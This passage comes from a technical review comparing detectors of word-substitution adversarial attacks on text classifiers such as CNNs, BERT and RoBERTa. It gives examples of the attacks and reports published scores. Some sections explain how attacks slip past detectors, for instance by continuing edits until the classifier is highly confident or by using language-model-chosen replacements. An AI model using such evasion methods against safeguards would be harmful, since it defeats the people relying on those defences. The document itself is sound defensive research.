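| | IMDb | +7.3 | +5.1 | +5.4 | +2.7 | +6.0 |
| | Yahoo! Answers | +4.9 | +5.0 | +6.3 | +14.2 | +15.1 |

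Twelve of the 30 scores fall and 18 rise. Every fall of more than 2.5 points involves PWWS or TextFooler on the two topic datasets, where the texts average fewer than 40 words. These two attacks also succeeded least often against RoBERTa on those datasets. If the test sets held fewer adversarial than clean texts as a result, that imbalance alone would lower F1. The falls are therefore weak evidence that RoBERTa makes these attacks harder to detect.

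### Removing one word at a time

FGWS and RS&V change many words at once and look at the combined effect. WDR, for word-level differential reaction, removes one word at a time and records what each removal does. Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, define it for a text x with predicted label y* as

WDR(xᵢ, f) = f(x∖xᵢ)_{y*} − max_{y ≠ y*} f(x∖xᵢ)_y

Here f gives logits, and x∖xᵢ is the text with the word xᵢ replaced by an "unknown" marker. The score is the logit of the originally predicted label minus the highest logit among the other labels, both computed after the replacement. A negative score means that replacing the word changes the prediction.

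One example is a scathing film review that mentions "the worst trash" and "a sick joke". The classifier labels it negative with a lead of 6.89. Removing "worst" reduces the lead more than removing any other listed word, but still leaves it at 3.43. The attack changes "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", and the label becomes positive with a lead of 4.02. Removing "tough" from the attacked version changes the positive label's lead to −1.50 − 2.14 = −3.64, so the label returns to negative. Removing "silly" instead gives −2.75. Even removing the harmless word "absolutely" now shrinks the lead to 0.79.

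The detector sorts the scores of all the words in a text and passes the list to a small model made of 29 shallow decision trees, which learns to tell clean texts from adversarial ones. Mosca and colleagues found that the first three entries in the list influenced this model most. That fits an attack that needs to replace only two or three words.

Their main experiment is a rare test of direct transfer. They trained a detector on PWWS attacks against DistilBERT, then used it without retraining to detect attacks against an LSTM, a CNN and BERT. They tested FGWS the same way, with its frequency threshold set on DistilBERT. The table gives F1 in per cent for two such experiments, one with film reviews and one with news.

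| Victim | IMDb, WDR | IMDb, FGWS | AG's News, WDR | AG's News, FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (used for training) | 92.1 | 89.5 | 93.6 | 89.5 |
| LSTM | 84.1 | 80.0 | 94.0 | 88.9 |
| CNN | 84.3 | 86.3 | 91.1 | 90.6 |
| BERT | 92.4 | 89.8 | 92.5 | 88.7 |

On news, the WDR detector works about equally well on all four victim models. On film reviews, it loses about eight points on the LSTM and CNN and none on BERT. The loss could arise because the detector's trees compare logits with fixed cut-offs, while the scale of the logits may differ between classifiers. Mosca and colleagues did not investigate the cause. Their 95% confidence intervals for the two small models are also wide, at more than three points either way.

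The experiment tests transfer in only one direction, from a pretrained model to small ones. Training the detector on a CNN and then using it on RoBERTa would test more directly whether a defence built for small classifiers carries over, but Mosca and colleagues did neither. Success on BERT is also less surprising than success on RoBERTa would be, because DistilBERT is a compressed copy of BERT. To run WDR on RoBERTa, a developer would have to choose what to substitute for a removed word, since RoBERTa's tokeniser never maps ordinary text to an "unknown" marker. RoBERTa's mask marker would be a natural choice.

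Text length affected WDR more than the architecture did. When Mosca and colleagues kept DistilBERT as the victim model but switched from IMDb to a set of short film reviews, F1 fell from 92.1% to 74.1%. They point out that a short text may contain only a few relevant words, so removing one can change the prediction even when the text is clean.

### Voting on labels alone

An attack usually tries many altered texts before it finds one that fools the classifier. Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues (2023), in *VoteTRANS*, reasoned that an adversarial example should therefore be surrounded by similar texts that the classifier labels correctly. Their detector takes one word of the input at a time, generates the replacements that an existing attack would consider, and collects the predicted label for each resulting text. It flags the input if the majority label for any word differs from the input's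 predicted label, or if the vote is tied. The detector uses only predicted labels and needs no training.

In one example, PWWS changed "test wireless public transport" in a news item to "tryout radiocommunication public transport", which changed a CNN's prediction from science and technology to business. When VoteTRANS replaced "radiocommunication" with "radio" or "wireless", the CNN predicted science and technology again.

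Nguyen-Son and colleagues report slightly higher F1 scores for detecting PWWS attacks on pretrained models than on an LSTM or CNN when the text comes from IMDb, but slightly lower scores when it comes from AG's News. On IMDb, F1 is 94.8% for the LSTM, 95.4% for the CNN, 96.9% for DistilBERT and 97.4% for BERT. On AG's News, it is 95.5% for the LSTM, 96.5% for the CNN, 95.3% for DistilBERT and 94.6% for BERT.

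RoBERTa also serves in these tests as a "support" classifier, whose votes count alongside the victim's, and this makes the scores harder to interpret. In the news example, the detector also replaced "project" with "plan" and with "task". Both times, the CNN predicted "business" and RoBERTa predicted "science and technology". The vote was tied, which is enough to flag the text, although the edits had not changed the CNN's prediction. Examples made for a CNN often fail to fool RoBERTa, so with a support model VoteTRANS can succeed simply because the two classifiers disagree. On AG's News with the CNN as victim, however, the detector scored 95.2% without any support model and 96.5% with RoBERTa, so most of its success in that case came from replacing words. Nguyen-Son and colleagues did not test RoBERTa as the victim, which would require a different support classifier.

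Voting makes VoteTRANS slower than FGWS and WDR. With the CNN as victim and RoBERTa as support, it took an average of 8.94 seconds per IMDb review, while the other two took about one second. When VoteTRANS checked only the most important 5% of the words, the time fell to about half a second and F1 was still 94.7%.

### Measuring how many words matter

TextDefense, like WDR, removes words one at a time, but it reduces the results to a single number. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TextDefense*, use the same kind of deletion score with which TextFooler ranks words, based on confidence rather than logits. They write sᵢ for the score of word i and combine the scores into

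H = −Σᵢ |sᵢ| log |sᵢ|

and flag the text if H exceeds a threshold. They call H an entropy, although the values |sᵢ| need not sum to 1 as probabilities would. A word with |sᵢ| = 0.01 adds 0.046 to the total, and a word with |sᵢ| = 0.3 adds 0.361. H is therefore large when many words each have a moderate effect. In the clean texts that Shen and colleagues examined, either no single word mattered much or a few relevant ones did. In adversarial texts many words mattered, including ones with no bearing on the label.

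The shape of the confidence function partly explains this pattern. With two labels, confidence is p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the predicted label's logit minus the other label's, and the slope is p(1 − p). The slope is 0.246 for the attacked romantic comedy text, at 56.3% confidence, and 0.001 for the original, at 99.9%. A small change in the logits therefore moves the confidence about 250 times as much in the attacked text as in the original, whichever word causes it. TextDefense may work partly because adversarial examples often have low confidence, which would apply to a CNN as much as to RoBERTa.

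TextDefense is the only deletion-based detector described here that its designers tested on RoBERTa. On Amazon product reviews, its AUC ranged from 97.2% to 98.0% for RoBERTa, depending on the attack, compared with 95.9% to 97.5% for BERT and 98.0% to 99.0% for DeBERTa. Its weakest result was on a small model, an LSTM trained on IMDb, with an average AUC of 81.4%. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the LSTM's low accuracy on that dataset.

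A detector can also use gradients to find suspicious words. Gradients measure how strongly a classifier's error responds to a tiny change in a token's vector. GradMask (Moon, Joty and Chi, 2022) uses them to find tokens that an attack may have altered, then masks those tokens. Computing gradients takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, while deleting each word in turn takes a pass for every word. However, computing gradients requires access to the classifier's weights.

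When Shen and colleagues replaced the deletion scores in TextDefense with gradients, the AUC fell to between 12% and 26%. They concluded that gradients do not capture how important a word is. But an AUC that far below 50% means that clean texts systematically got the higher scores, so flagging low scores instead of high ones would give an AUC of 74% to 88%. Gradients were therefore quite informative in this test, but with the opposite sign from the one expected. The test is only weak evidence about GradMask, which uses gradients to select tokens and does not compute H.

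### Does the shared assumption depend on the architecture?

These detectors all assume that a clean text usually keeps its predicted label after a few edits and an adversarial text usually doesn't. FGWS, RS&V and VoteTRANS replace words with synonyms, while WDR, TextDefense and GradMask remove or mask words. If the assumption held only for small classifiers, all six detectors would fail on RoBERTa.

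For many attacks, the part about adversarial texts follows from the attack's stopping rule. As Mosca and colleagues describe them, greedy attacks such as PWWS and TextFooler replace one word at a time until the prediction changes. The classifier still predicted the correct label just before the last replacement, so undoing that replacement always restores the correct label. This holds for any classifier, because it depends only on the stopping rule.

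A detector can't undo the replacement exactly without information about which word was altered or what the original was. It inserts a synonym or leaves a gap, and classifiers could differ in how they react to this approximate repair. The accuracies published by Mozes and colleagues allow a rough comparison. On the long reviews in IMDb, the replacements made by FGWS recovered about 79% of the accuracy the CNN had lost to the PWWS attack, compared with 68% for the LSTM and 66% for RoBERTa. On the short passages in SST-2, the shares were 54%, 68% and 55%. Errors caused by the attack may be somewhat harder to reverse in RoBERTa than in the CNN on long reviews, but there was no such difference on short passages.

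No stopping rule guarantees that clean predictions are stable, so this part of the assumption has to be measured. When Mozes and colleagues applied FGWS to clean IMDb reviews, accuracy changed by 0.0 points for the CNN, +1.0 for the LSTM and −0.2 for RoBERTa. On SST-2 the changes were −1.8, −2.9 and −1.8. RS&V edits the text far more heavily. When Wang and colleagues tested it on clean text, the CNN lost between 0.2 and 0.9 points of accuracy, while RoBERTa lost 0.1 points on AG's News and gained 0.4 on IMDb and 1.3 on Yahoo! Answers. These results make it unlikely that RoBERTa is much more sensitive to synonyms in clean text than a CNN is, but they don't give the false positive rates, because accuracy stays the same if as many predictions become wrong as become right.

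How well the classifier has learned its task may matter more than its architecture. Shen and colleagues trained the same type of model on training sets of 500 to 500,000 Yelp reviews. As its accuracy rose from 91.2% to 97.6%, TextDefense's average AUC rose from 93.8% to 97.3%. A better classifier probably leaves fewer clean texts close to the boundary between two labels, where a harmless edit can flip the prediction.

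This would help explain the mixed results for RoBERTa. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, RoBERTa was 7.0 points more accurate than the CNN on clean IMDb reviews, and both FGWS and RS&V scored higher on RoBERTa than on the CNN. On AG's News, RoBERTa was only 1.4 points more accurate, and both detectors scored slightly lower on it. On Yahoo! Answers, where the difference was 5.2 points, FGWS scored higher on RoBERTa and RS&V scored lower. Three datasets are too few to establish the pattern, and RoBERTa differs from the CNN in many other ways.

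The assumption fails more clearly when the attacker keeps changing the text after the label first flips. Shen and colleagues ran their attacks until the classifier's confidence in the correct label fell below a target. When they lowered the target from 20% to 2%, TextDefense's AUC fell from 93.0% to 66.2% against TextFooler and from 91.0% to 67.1% against PWWS. WDR has the same weakness. On AG's News, Nguyen-Son and colleagues measured its F1 at 25.0% for adversarial texts that the victim classified with at least 90% confidence, compared with 79.2% for VoteTRANS.

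Pushing that far makes the attack harder and its output worse. At the 2% target, TextFooler succeeded on 76% of the texts instead of 93% and changed 23% of the words instead of 13%. Only 22% of the resulting texts passed an automatic grammar check, compared with 42% at the 20% target.

Differences in confidence therefore complicate every comparison of detector scores between a CNN and RoBERTa. If attacks on one classifier tend to end with higher confidence in the wrong label, detectors will score lower on that classifier for that reason alone. A fairer test would push the adversarial examples for both classifiers to the same confidence before running the detector, but none of the studies that produced these scores reports such a test.

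## Detectors that use a separate language model to find replaced words

A detector that looks for odd words in the text alone should work with any classifier, because a word like "odoriferous" is odd in a review of a romantic comedy whichever classifier reads it. The detector would give a text the same score whether it protected a CNN or RoBERTa, so a developer could change the classifier without retuning the detector.

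A detector that uses a separate language model can still depend on the victim classifier in two ways. First, an attack queries the victim until the predicted label flips, so the victim determines which altered texts reach the detector. Second, most of these detectors also query the victim. They use a language model to select or replace some words, then compare the victim's predictions before and after the change.

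### Perplexity

The simplest detector of this kind never queries the victim. It runs the text through GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that predicts each token from the ones before it, and flags the text if the tokens are too surprising on average. For a text of N tokens, the score is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) used this detector as a baseline in *RTD-Guard*. Against TextFooler, the baseline's AUC was 88.6% on AG's News but only 75.1% on IMDb and 76.8% on Yelp restaurant reviews. Text length probably explains part of the gap, since the median length in their data is 44 words for news items and 161 for IMDb reviews. If one replacement lowers a word's log-probability by 5, perplexity rises by 12% in a text of 44 tokens but by only 3% in one of 161, which is far less than the variation in perplexity among clean reviews.

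Perplexity does worse still when the attack produces fluent text. TF-adj is a version of TextFooler with stricter limits on grammar and fluency. On Yelp, with the false positive rate fixed at 10%, perplexity caught 13.9% of TF-adj's examples, compared with the 10% that random flagging would catch. All these attacks targeted BERT, so the results don't show how perplexity would do on examples made for a CNN or RoBERTa.

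### DISP

*Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) introduced DISP, which trains a model to recognise altered words instead of relying on how unexpected each word is. Its two parts, a discriminator and an estimator, are both built on BERT. The discriminator computes a contextual representation of every token and uses it to label the token as altered or original. For each token labelled as altered, the estimator takes the two tokens on either side, puts a mask marker in the middle, and predicts a static word vector for the masked position. DISP then inserts the word whose vector is closest to the prediction, and the victim model classifies the repaired text.

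Zhou and colleagues trained the discriminator on texts in which they had inserted, deleted or swapped letters, or replaced words with random ones or with one of their ten nearest neighbours among static word vectors. The discriminator was worst at recognising neighbour replacements, which most resemble a word-substitution attack. On SST-2, its F1 for individual tokens was 92.8% for inserted letters and 51.5% for neighbour replacements. On IMDb, it found only 20.6% of the neighbour replacements, and only 20.2% of the tokens it flagged were correct.

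BERT classified the repaired texts much more accurately than one would expect from these figures. The neighbour replacements lowered its accuracy on IMDb from 94.3% to 86.2%, and DISP brought it back to 93.5%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this recovery to the richer context in long reviews. Another possible explanation is that changing almost any words can disrupt an attack, as the random replacements in RS&V do.

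The romantic comedy example fits the second explanation. When Mozes and colleagues ran DISP on the attacked sentence, it changed one of the two replaced words, "impertinent", to "little", but missed the other, "odoriferous". It also changed "a" to "the" unnecessarily. RoBERTa nevertheless labelled the result positive, with 79.3% confidence.

Zhou and colleagues found that DISP raised BERT's accuracy on SST-2 from 63.5% to 80.8%, averaged over all their attacks. When they restored the original word wherever the discriminator had flagged a token, accuracy reached 84.3%, still 8 points below the 92.3% on clean text. Missed words therefore lowered accuracy more than poor repairs did. When they trained DISP on IMDb instead of SST-2, BERT's accuracy under attack on SST-2 was only 0.8 points lower. DISP thus transferred from one set of film reviews to another, but both experiments tested it only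 with BERT.

### DISP with a CNN and with RoBERTa

In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, DISP's average F1 on AG's News was 8.5 points lower with RoBERTa as the victim model than with the CNN. It was 8.5 points higher on IMDb and almost the same on Yahoo! Answers. The largest drop for any single attack was under PWWS on AG's News, where F1 fell from 85.0% to 65.3%.

The next table breaks down the AG's News results. "Accuracy lost" is the drop in the undefended classifier's accuracy under attack, in percentage points. "Share restored" is the percentage of that loss that DISP's repairs recovered, calculated from the published accuracies.

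| Attack | Accuracy lost, CNN | Accuracy lost, RoBERTa | F1, CNN | F1, RoBERTa | Share restored, CNN | Share restored, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 55.0 | 14.8 | 85.0 | 65.3 | 72 | 41 |
| TextFooler | 67.3 | 18.9 | 80.8 | 67.3 | 66 | 43 |
| Genetic | 48.5 | 21.6 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 69 | 60 |
| HLA | 50.2 | 24.7 | 85.9 | 85.3 | 74 | 73 |
| PSO | 55.7 | 26.7 | 85.8 | 84.9 | 75 | 72 |

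For RoBERTa, F1 is lowest for the attacks that succeeded least often. Part of this may again come from the imbalance between clean and adversarial texts. Wang and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts per dataset, and PWWS succeeded on about 550 against the CNN and 148 against RoBERTa. If DISP caught 80% of the successful examples and wrongly flagged 10% of 1,000 clean texts for both models, its F1 would be 80.7% for the CNN and 64.6% for RoBERTa.

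The share of lost accuracy that DISP restores hardly depends on the number of successful examples, and it also falls sharply for PWWS and TextFooler. DISP therefore seems to restore less of the accuracy lost to these two attacks when they target RoBERTa on news items. For HLA and PSO there is almost no difference. On IMDb, DISP restores more of the lost accuracy for RoBERTa than for the CNN, at 64% against 53% averaged over the five attacks.

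### How the victim affects a detector that reads only the text

DISP's discriminator doesn't use the victim classifier, so it flags the same words in a given text whichever classifier it protects. Its results can still vary between classifiers because each one has a different set of adversarial examples.

One difference is that TextFooler replaces more words to fool BERT than to fool a CNN. At the rates that Jin and colleagues measured on IMDb, it would change about 8 words for a CNN and 14 for BERT in a review of 227 words, the average length in Wang and colleagues' data. If the discriminator finds each replaced word with a probability of 20.6%, independently of the others, it finds at least one of 8 words 84% of the time and at least one of 14 words 96% of the time. Being harder to fool can therefore make a classifier easier to protect, because the discriminator has more replaced words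 to find. This would explain why DISP does better with RoBERTa on IMDb.

A news item has far fewer words, so an attack can leave fewer traces. The few PWWS and TextFooler examples that fool RoBERTa on AG's News may also be unusual. Some of the original items may have been borderline between two topics, or the replacement may have changed what the item was about. In either case, a model that looks for odd words would have little to find, and a plausible repair might not restore the original label.

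Researchers could test these explanations by running the detector on texts that fool both the CNN and RoBERTa. The discriminator would flag the same words for both classifiers, so any remaining difference would have to come from how the repair affects each one. Wang and colleagues' results can't separate the two effects.

### MLMD

*Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced MLMD, a detector that drops the trained discriminator and tests every word in turn. It is based on the conjecture that adversarial examples lie outside the region occupied by normal text. A masked language model has learned to fill gaps with normal text, so masking and refilling a word should move an adversarial example back towards that region and leave a clean text roughly where it was.

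MLMD masks one word at a time, and RoBERTa supplies its three most likely words for the gap. RoBERTa is part of the detector here, not the victim. The victim then classifies every refilled text. For a text x of n words with k fillings per gap, where uᵢⱼ is the text with word i replaced by the j-th filling, the score is

S(x) = (number of texts uᵢⱼ with a different label from x) / (n × k)

A high score S means that the label changes easily, and MLMD flags the text if S exceeds a threshold. Zhang and colleagues originally counted the labels that stayed the same, which is equivalent.

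They tested MLMD on attacks against a CNN, an LSTM, BERT and ALBERT. Each combination of victim and dataset had 500 clean and 500 adversarial texts, so differences in attack success can't distort F1. A follow-up, *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), added results for GradMask, which masks the tokens with the largest gradients and measures the change in the victim's confidence. The table gives the follow-up's F1 scores, in per cent, under PWWS.

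| Victim | AG's News, MLMD | AG's News, GradMask | IMDb, MLMD | IMDb, GradMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 96.5 | 83.6 | 90.3 | 78.9 |
| LSTM | 95.5 | 86.0 | 89.0 | 78.9 |
| BERT | 96.1 | 95.5 | 94.5 | 94.3 |
| ALBERT | 95.0 | 90.8 | 95.0 | 95.1 |

On news, MLMD works about equally well for all four victim models. On film reviews, it scores 4 to 6 points lower for the small models than for the pretrained ones. GradMask has a much larger gap in the same direction, over 15 points on IMDb. Both detectors therefore do better on IMDb when the victim model is pretrained, although one might expect them to do worse.

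Zhang and colleagues attribute GradMask's low scores to the victim models' confidence. Transformers tend to predict with very high confidence, so masking an important word can cause a large drop. CNNs and LSTMs predict with more moderate confidence, which leaves a smaller difference between clean and adversarial texts. MLMD's results fit this explanation, because MLMD counts changed labels regardless of how much the confidence changes.

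Most of MLMD's signal comes from removing words and querying the victim again, as in WDR, and less comes from the language model. In the 2023 study, Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that masked each word but didn't refill it. On AG's News under PWWS, its F1 was 93.9% for the CNN, 91.1% for the LSTM and 93.1% for BERT, between 2.6 and 4.4 points below the full method. MLMD is therefore closer to the detectors that edit the text than to one that scores the text alone.

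Neither study tested RoBERTa as the victim. If one had, the detector and the victim would have shared a pretrained model, and both might have missed the same odd words. The nearest available evidence is reassuring. When Zhang and colleagues used BERT as the detector's language model against TextFooler on IMDb, F1 was 94.2% with BERT as the victim, compared with 91.3% for the CNN and 90.5% for the LSTM.

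MLMD's main drawback is the number of model runs it needs. A 43-word news item requires 43 runs of the language model and 129 queries to the victim model, and a 215-word review requires 645 queries. The 2025 version, GradMLMD, masks only the 30% of words with the largest gradients, which cuts the queries by about 70%. F1 fell by no more than 0.5 points, if at all, in 43 of 48 settings. Unlike MLMD, however, GradMLMD needs access to the victim model's weights.

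Zhang and colleagues argue that an adaptive attacker would struggle, because the altered text would have to fool the classifier and still score as normal under the language model. They did not test this, and unlike BAE, none of their four attacks takes its replacement words from a language model.

### RTD-Guard

Zhu and colleagues published RTD-Guard in March 2026. It uses ELECTRA, a language model whose pretraining closely resembles the detection of replaced words. During that pretraining, a generator fills masked positions, typically 15% of the tokens, with plausible alternatives. A second model, the discriminator, learns to label every token as original or replaced. RTD-Guard uses the discriminator as it stands, without further training:

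1. The discriminator gives each token a probability of being a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities.
3. The victim classifies the original text x and the masked text x′.
4. If c is the label predicted for x, RTD-Guard flags x when (f(x)_c − f(x′)_c)² > 0.09, which means that the confidence in c has moved by more than 0.3.

In one example, the attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a news item about an e-mail scam. BERT's prediction changed from science and technology, with 97% confidence, to world news, with 54%. RTD-Guard masked "hoax", "battalion" and part of "leiter", along with an unaltered "chief" earlier in the text. BERT then predicted science and technology again, with 96% confidence. Its confidence in world news therefore fell from 54% to at most 4%, so the score is at least 0.25.

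Zhu and colleagues explain that the discriminator locates attacked words better than gradients do because gradients pick out the words that matter most for the prediction. In a clean review those are words such as "brilliant", and masking several of them can change the label and cause a false alarm. The discriminator picks out the least natural tokens, which in a clean text tend to be names and rare terms that matter less for the label. When Zhu and colleagues masked more tokens, GradMask's accuracy on clean texts fell sharply, while RTD-Guard's overall F1 stayed stable or improved.

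How RTD-Guard neutralises the five tokens makes little difference. On AG's News under BAE, AUC was 97.8% with masking, 97.3% with an "unknown" marker, 96.5% with deletion and 96.7% when a language model refilled the gaps. The size of the discriminator matters slightly more. In the same test, AUC was 95.2% with 14 million parameters, 97.1% with 110 million and 97.8% with the default 335 million, which is more than twice the size of RoBERTa base.

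### Detection of BAE, and running time

BAE is a hard test for detectors that look for unusual words, because BERT proposes the replacements. The table gives each detector's AUC in per cent for BAE attacks on BERT, and the total time it took to process 2,444 AG's News texts on one graphics card. MLE and RDE are density methods, which measure how typical the victim model's internal vectors are.

| Detector | AG's News | IMDb | Yelp | Time in seconds |
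|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity | 66.3 | 65.0 | 66.5 | 123.1 |
| FGWS | 71.6 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 78.3 |
| MLE | 91.2 | 93.6 | 66.3 | 40.6 |
| RDE | 95.3 | 95.6 | 95.3 | 63.9 |
| GradMask | 94.5 | 95.2 | 97.4 | 168.3 |
| WDR | 95.8 | 95.7 | 97.2 | 384.1 |
| RTD-Guard | 97.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 | 35.3 |

FGWS has an AUC of about 71% under BAE on all three datasets, compared with about 91% under PWWS. FGWS looks for rare words, but BAE chooses replacements with a language model, which often proposes common ones. This weakness comes from the attack, not from the size of the victim model, so a study that tested only PWWS and TextFooler would miss it. The low value for MLE on Yelp may be a copying error, since all three of its published scores there are identical under BAE and PWWS.

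RTD-Guard also looks for words that don't fit their context, yet it detects BAE attacks almost as well as PWWS attacks. This is probably because its ELECTRA discriminator was pretrained to recognise words proposed by a masked language model, and BAE also uses a masked language model to choose replacements. Across the three datasets and four attacks, RTD-Guard had the highest AUC in 11 of 12 cases. The exception was TF-adj on IMDb, where RDE scored 98.0% and RTD-Guard 96.5%.

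RTD-Guard was also the fastest detector that Zhu and colleagues timed, taking 35.3 seconds on the 2,444 texts. BERT alone needed 8.9 seconds to classify them, so RTD-Guard's two queries account for 17.8 seconds and its discriminator for the other 17.5. WDR took about 11 times as long as RTD-Guard because it queries the victim once for every word, and the gap should widen on longer texts. Zhu and colleagues did not time DISP or MLMD, but MLMD would probably be slower than WDR because it makes three queries per word.

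The timings depend partly on how each detector is programmed. GradMask and RTD-Guard both need only a few passes through a network for each text, yet GradMask took almost five times as long. Nguyen-Son and colleagues found that FGWS and WDR took about the same time per IMDb review, but in these timings WDR took five times as long as FGWS.

### RTD-Guard's untested victims

Zhu and colleagues write that word substitution leaves traces that can be detected regardless of the victim model's architecture. But they tested RTD-Guard only on fine-tuned BERT models, not on a CNN, an LSTM or RoBERTa.

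RTD-Guard's first two steps would transfer to any of these, since the discriminator reads only the text, but the last two depend on the victim model. If CNNs and LSTMs give more moderate confidence scores, masking may more often change their confidence by less than the 0.3 threshold, and RTD-Guard could lose accuracy on them as GradMask does. A developer could lower the threshold, but that would not help if the scores of clean and adversarial texts overlapped.

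Victim models also process the mask marker differently. RoBERTa was pretrained on text containing its own mask marker, whereas a word-level CNN would normally map such a marker to its unknown-word vector. Because ELECTRA and RoBERTa split words into different pieces, a developer would also have to match the flagged pieces to RoBERTa's tokens before masking them.

Good results on RoBERTa seem likely because it is similar to BERT, though DISP's F1 under TextFooler on AG's News was 81.1% with BERT as the victim and 67.3% with RoBERTa. The missing test would be easy to run because Zhu and colleagues took their adversarial examples from the benchmark of Yoo and colleagues, who also released examples made for a CNN, an LSTM and RoBERTa.

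## Detectors that read the classifier's internal representations

Before a classifier assigns a label, it computes a vector for the whole text. This vector holds far more information than the label and its confidence, and some detectors use it. They rely on the assumption that the vectors of clean training texts with the same label form a dense cluster. An attack moves a text out of its cluster but doesn't make it much like the texts in another cluster, so its vector should land where training vectors are sparse.

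A developer can measure sparseness from clean training texts, without editing the input or collecting adversarial examples. But the result depends on how the vectors are arranged, which varies between classifiers. In the CNN of Jin and colleagues, the text vector would hold the highest score from each of 300 filters. In the LSTM of Alzantot and colleagues, it would hold 128 numbers, and in RoBERTa base it holds 768. These detectors are therefore the most likely to depend on the victim's architecture.

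### The Gaussian score

The simplest density detector fits a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to each label's cloud. Yoo and colleagues adapted it from a detector for images and call it MLE, after the maximum-likelihood estimates it uses:

1. Run clean training texts through the classifier. For each label, compute the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together.
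2. For a new text, compute its vector z and its predicted label.
3. With μ and Σ for that label, compute d²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ), and flag the text if the result is large.

The quantity d is the Mahalanobis distance. It measures each deviation from the mean relative to the usual spread in that direction.

Suppose each vector has two numbers, which vary independently around a mean of (0, 0). The first has a standard deviation of 4 and the second of 0.5, so the variances are 16 and 0.25. A text at (4, 0) has d² = 16/16 = 1, which is ordinary. A text at (0, 2) is half as far from the mean in straight-line distance, but it has d² = 4/0.25 = 16. If the vectors of clean texts follow a Gaussian distribution, only about one clean text in 3,000 scores higher than that.

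The estimates are harder with longer vectors. A covariance matrix for 768 numbers has 295,296 distinct entries, compared with 45,150 for the CNN's 300 numbers and 8,256 for the LSTM's 128. Yoo and colleagues estimated the entries from 8,000 training texts, divided among two or four labels.

### How RDE changes the estimate

Yoo and colleagues' own detector, robust density estimation (RDE), scores texts in the same way but makes two changes to the estimate.

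RDE first shortens the vectors with kernel principal component analysis (PCA). Ordinary PCA finds the directions along which the training vectors vary most and discards the rest. Kernel PCA does the same after transforming the vectors, so it can also capture curved patterns. RDE keeps 100 directions, so each covariance matrix has only 5,050 distinct entries.

RDE then ignores outliers, because a few unusual training texts can shift the mean towards themselves and inflate the covariance, which makes adversarial examples look less unusual. It uses a method called minimum covariance determinant, which searches for the most compact subset of the training vectors, by default just over half of them, and estimates the mean and covariance from that subset.

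The table gives the percentage of TextFooler examples that each detector caught when it wrongly flagged 10% of clean texts. The table includes FGWS, the rare-word detector, for comparison.

| Dataset | Victim | FGWS | Gaussian score | RDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | BERT | 84.6 | 86.3 | 96.6 |
| | RoBERTa | 85.1 | 80.5 | 98.9 |
| AG's News | BERT | 82.4 | 77.8 | 95.8 |
| | RoBERTa | 78.8 | 82.5 | 92.9 |
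| Yelp | BERT | 84.6 | 41.3 | 97.9 |
| | RoBERTa | 83.5 | 95.0 | 96.4 |
| SST-2 | BERT | 60.8 | 33.3 | 66.1 |
| | RoBERTa | 61.6 | 44.2 | 74.1 |

With RoBERTa as the victim model, the Gaussian score detects 80.5% of the examples on IMDb but only 44.2% on SST-2. The attack and the architecture are the same in both cases, so a low detection rate on one dataset is weak evidence that a detector is unsuited to RoBERTa. Yoo and colleagues suggest that SST-2 is harder because its texts are short, with a median of 16 words compared with 161 for IMDb. Outliers also seem to matter more on SST-2, where ignoring them raised the detection rate from 63.2% to 74.1%, compared with a rise from 98.5% to 98.9% on IMDb.

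RDE detects attacks on RoBERTa about as well as attacks on BERT. Across 15 combinations of dataset and attack, its AUC is higher for RoBERTa in nine and higher for BERT in six, and the difference never exceeds 2.7 points. On AG's News, all four attacks are slightly harder to detect with RoBERTa. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, DISP, FGWS and RS&V also scored lower on AG's News with RoBERTa than with BERT. Those three detectors don't use internal vectors, so the cause may be the adversarial examples themselves.

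The largest difference between the victim models is for the Gaussian score on Yelp, which catches 41.3% of the examples for BERT and 95.0% for RoBERTa. Its AUC for BERT is between 66.5% and 67.5% under all four attacks. Zhu and colleagues' similarly low figure for this method on Yelp looked like a possible copying error, but these results suggest it is probably about right. Yoo and colleagues do not explain the failure. RDE uses the same BERT vectors and catches 97.9%, so the vectors contain the information and the plain Gaussian estimate fails to extract it.

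Like the other detectors, RDE works better against some attacks than others. FGWS caught 80.8% of PWWS examples made for RoBERTa on SST-2, compared with 67.7% for RDE. But under BAE on IMDb, RDE, which doesn't depend on rare words, caught 95.3%, compared with 61.5% for FGWS. RDE's AUC for RoBERTa on IMDb fell from 98.6% to 92.9% when TextFooler continued until the classifier was at least 90% confident in the wrong label.

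Yoo and colleagues published no detection scores for the benchmark's CNN and LSTM, so their results show only that RDE transfers between two pretrained models when each has its own density estimate.

### How the shape of the cloud affects distances

Three properties of pretrained transformers could distort the distances a detector measures between vectors. The vectors often share a large common component, so they point in roughly the same direction (anisotropy). A few numbers in each vector may be far larger than the rest (outlier dimensions). Fine-tuning also moves the vectors of texts with the same label closer together in the last layers.

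How the first two affect a distance depends on its formula. For the vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1), cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is only 0.0001. Without the first number, it would be 1, because the vectors would be at right angles. The shared 100 doesn't affect Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, because subtracting one vector from the other cancels it out. But if the first number varied between 80 and 120 from text to text, it would largely determine the Euclidean distance.

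Mahalanobis distance avoids both problems, at least in exact arithmetic. Subtracting the mean removes any component that all the vectors share. Multiplying one coordinate by 100 in every vector multiplies both its squared deviations and its variance by 10,000, so their ratio stays the same. Mahalanobis distance is weak in directions along which the training vectors hardly vary, because it divides by a variance close to zero.

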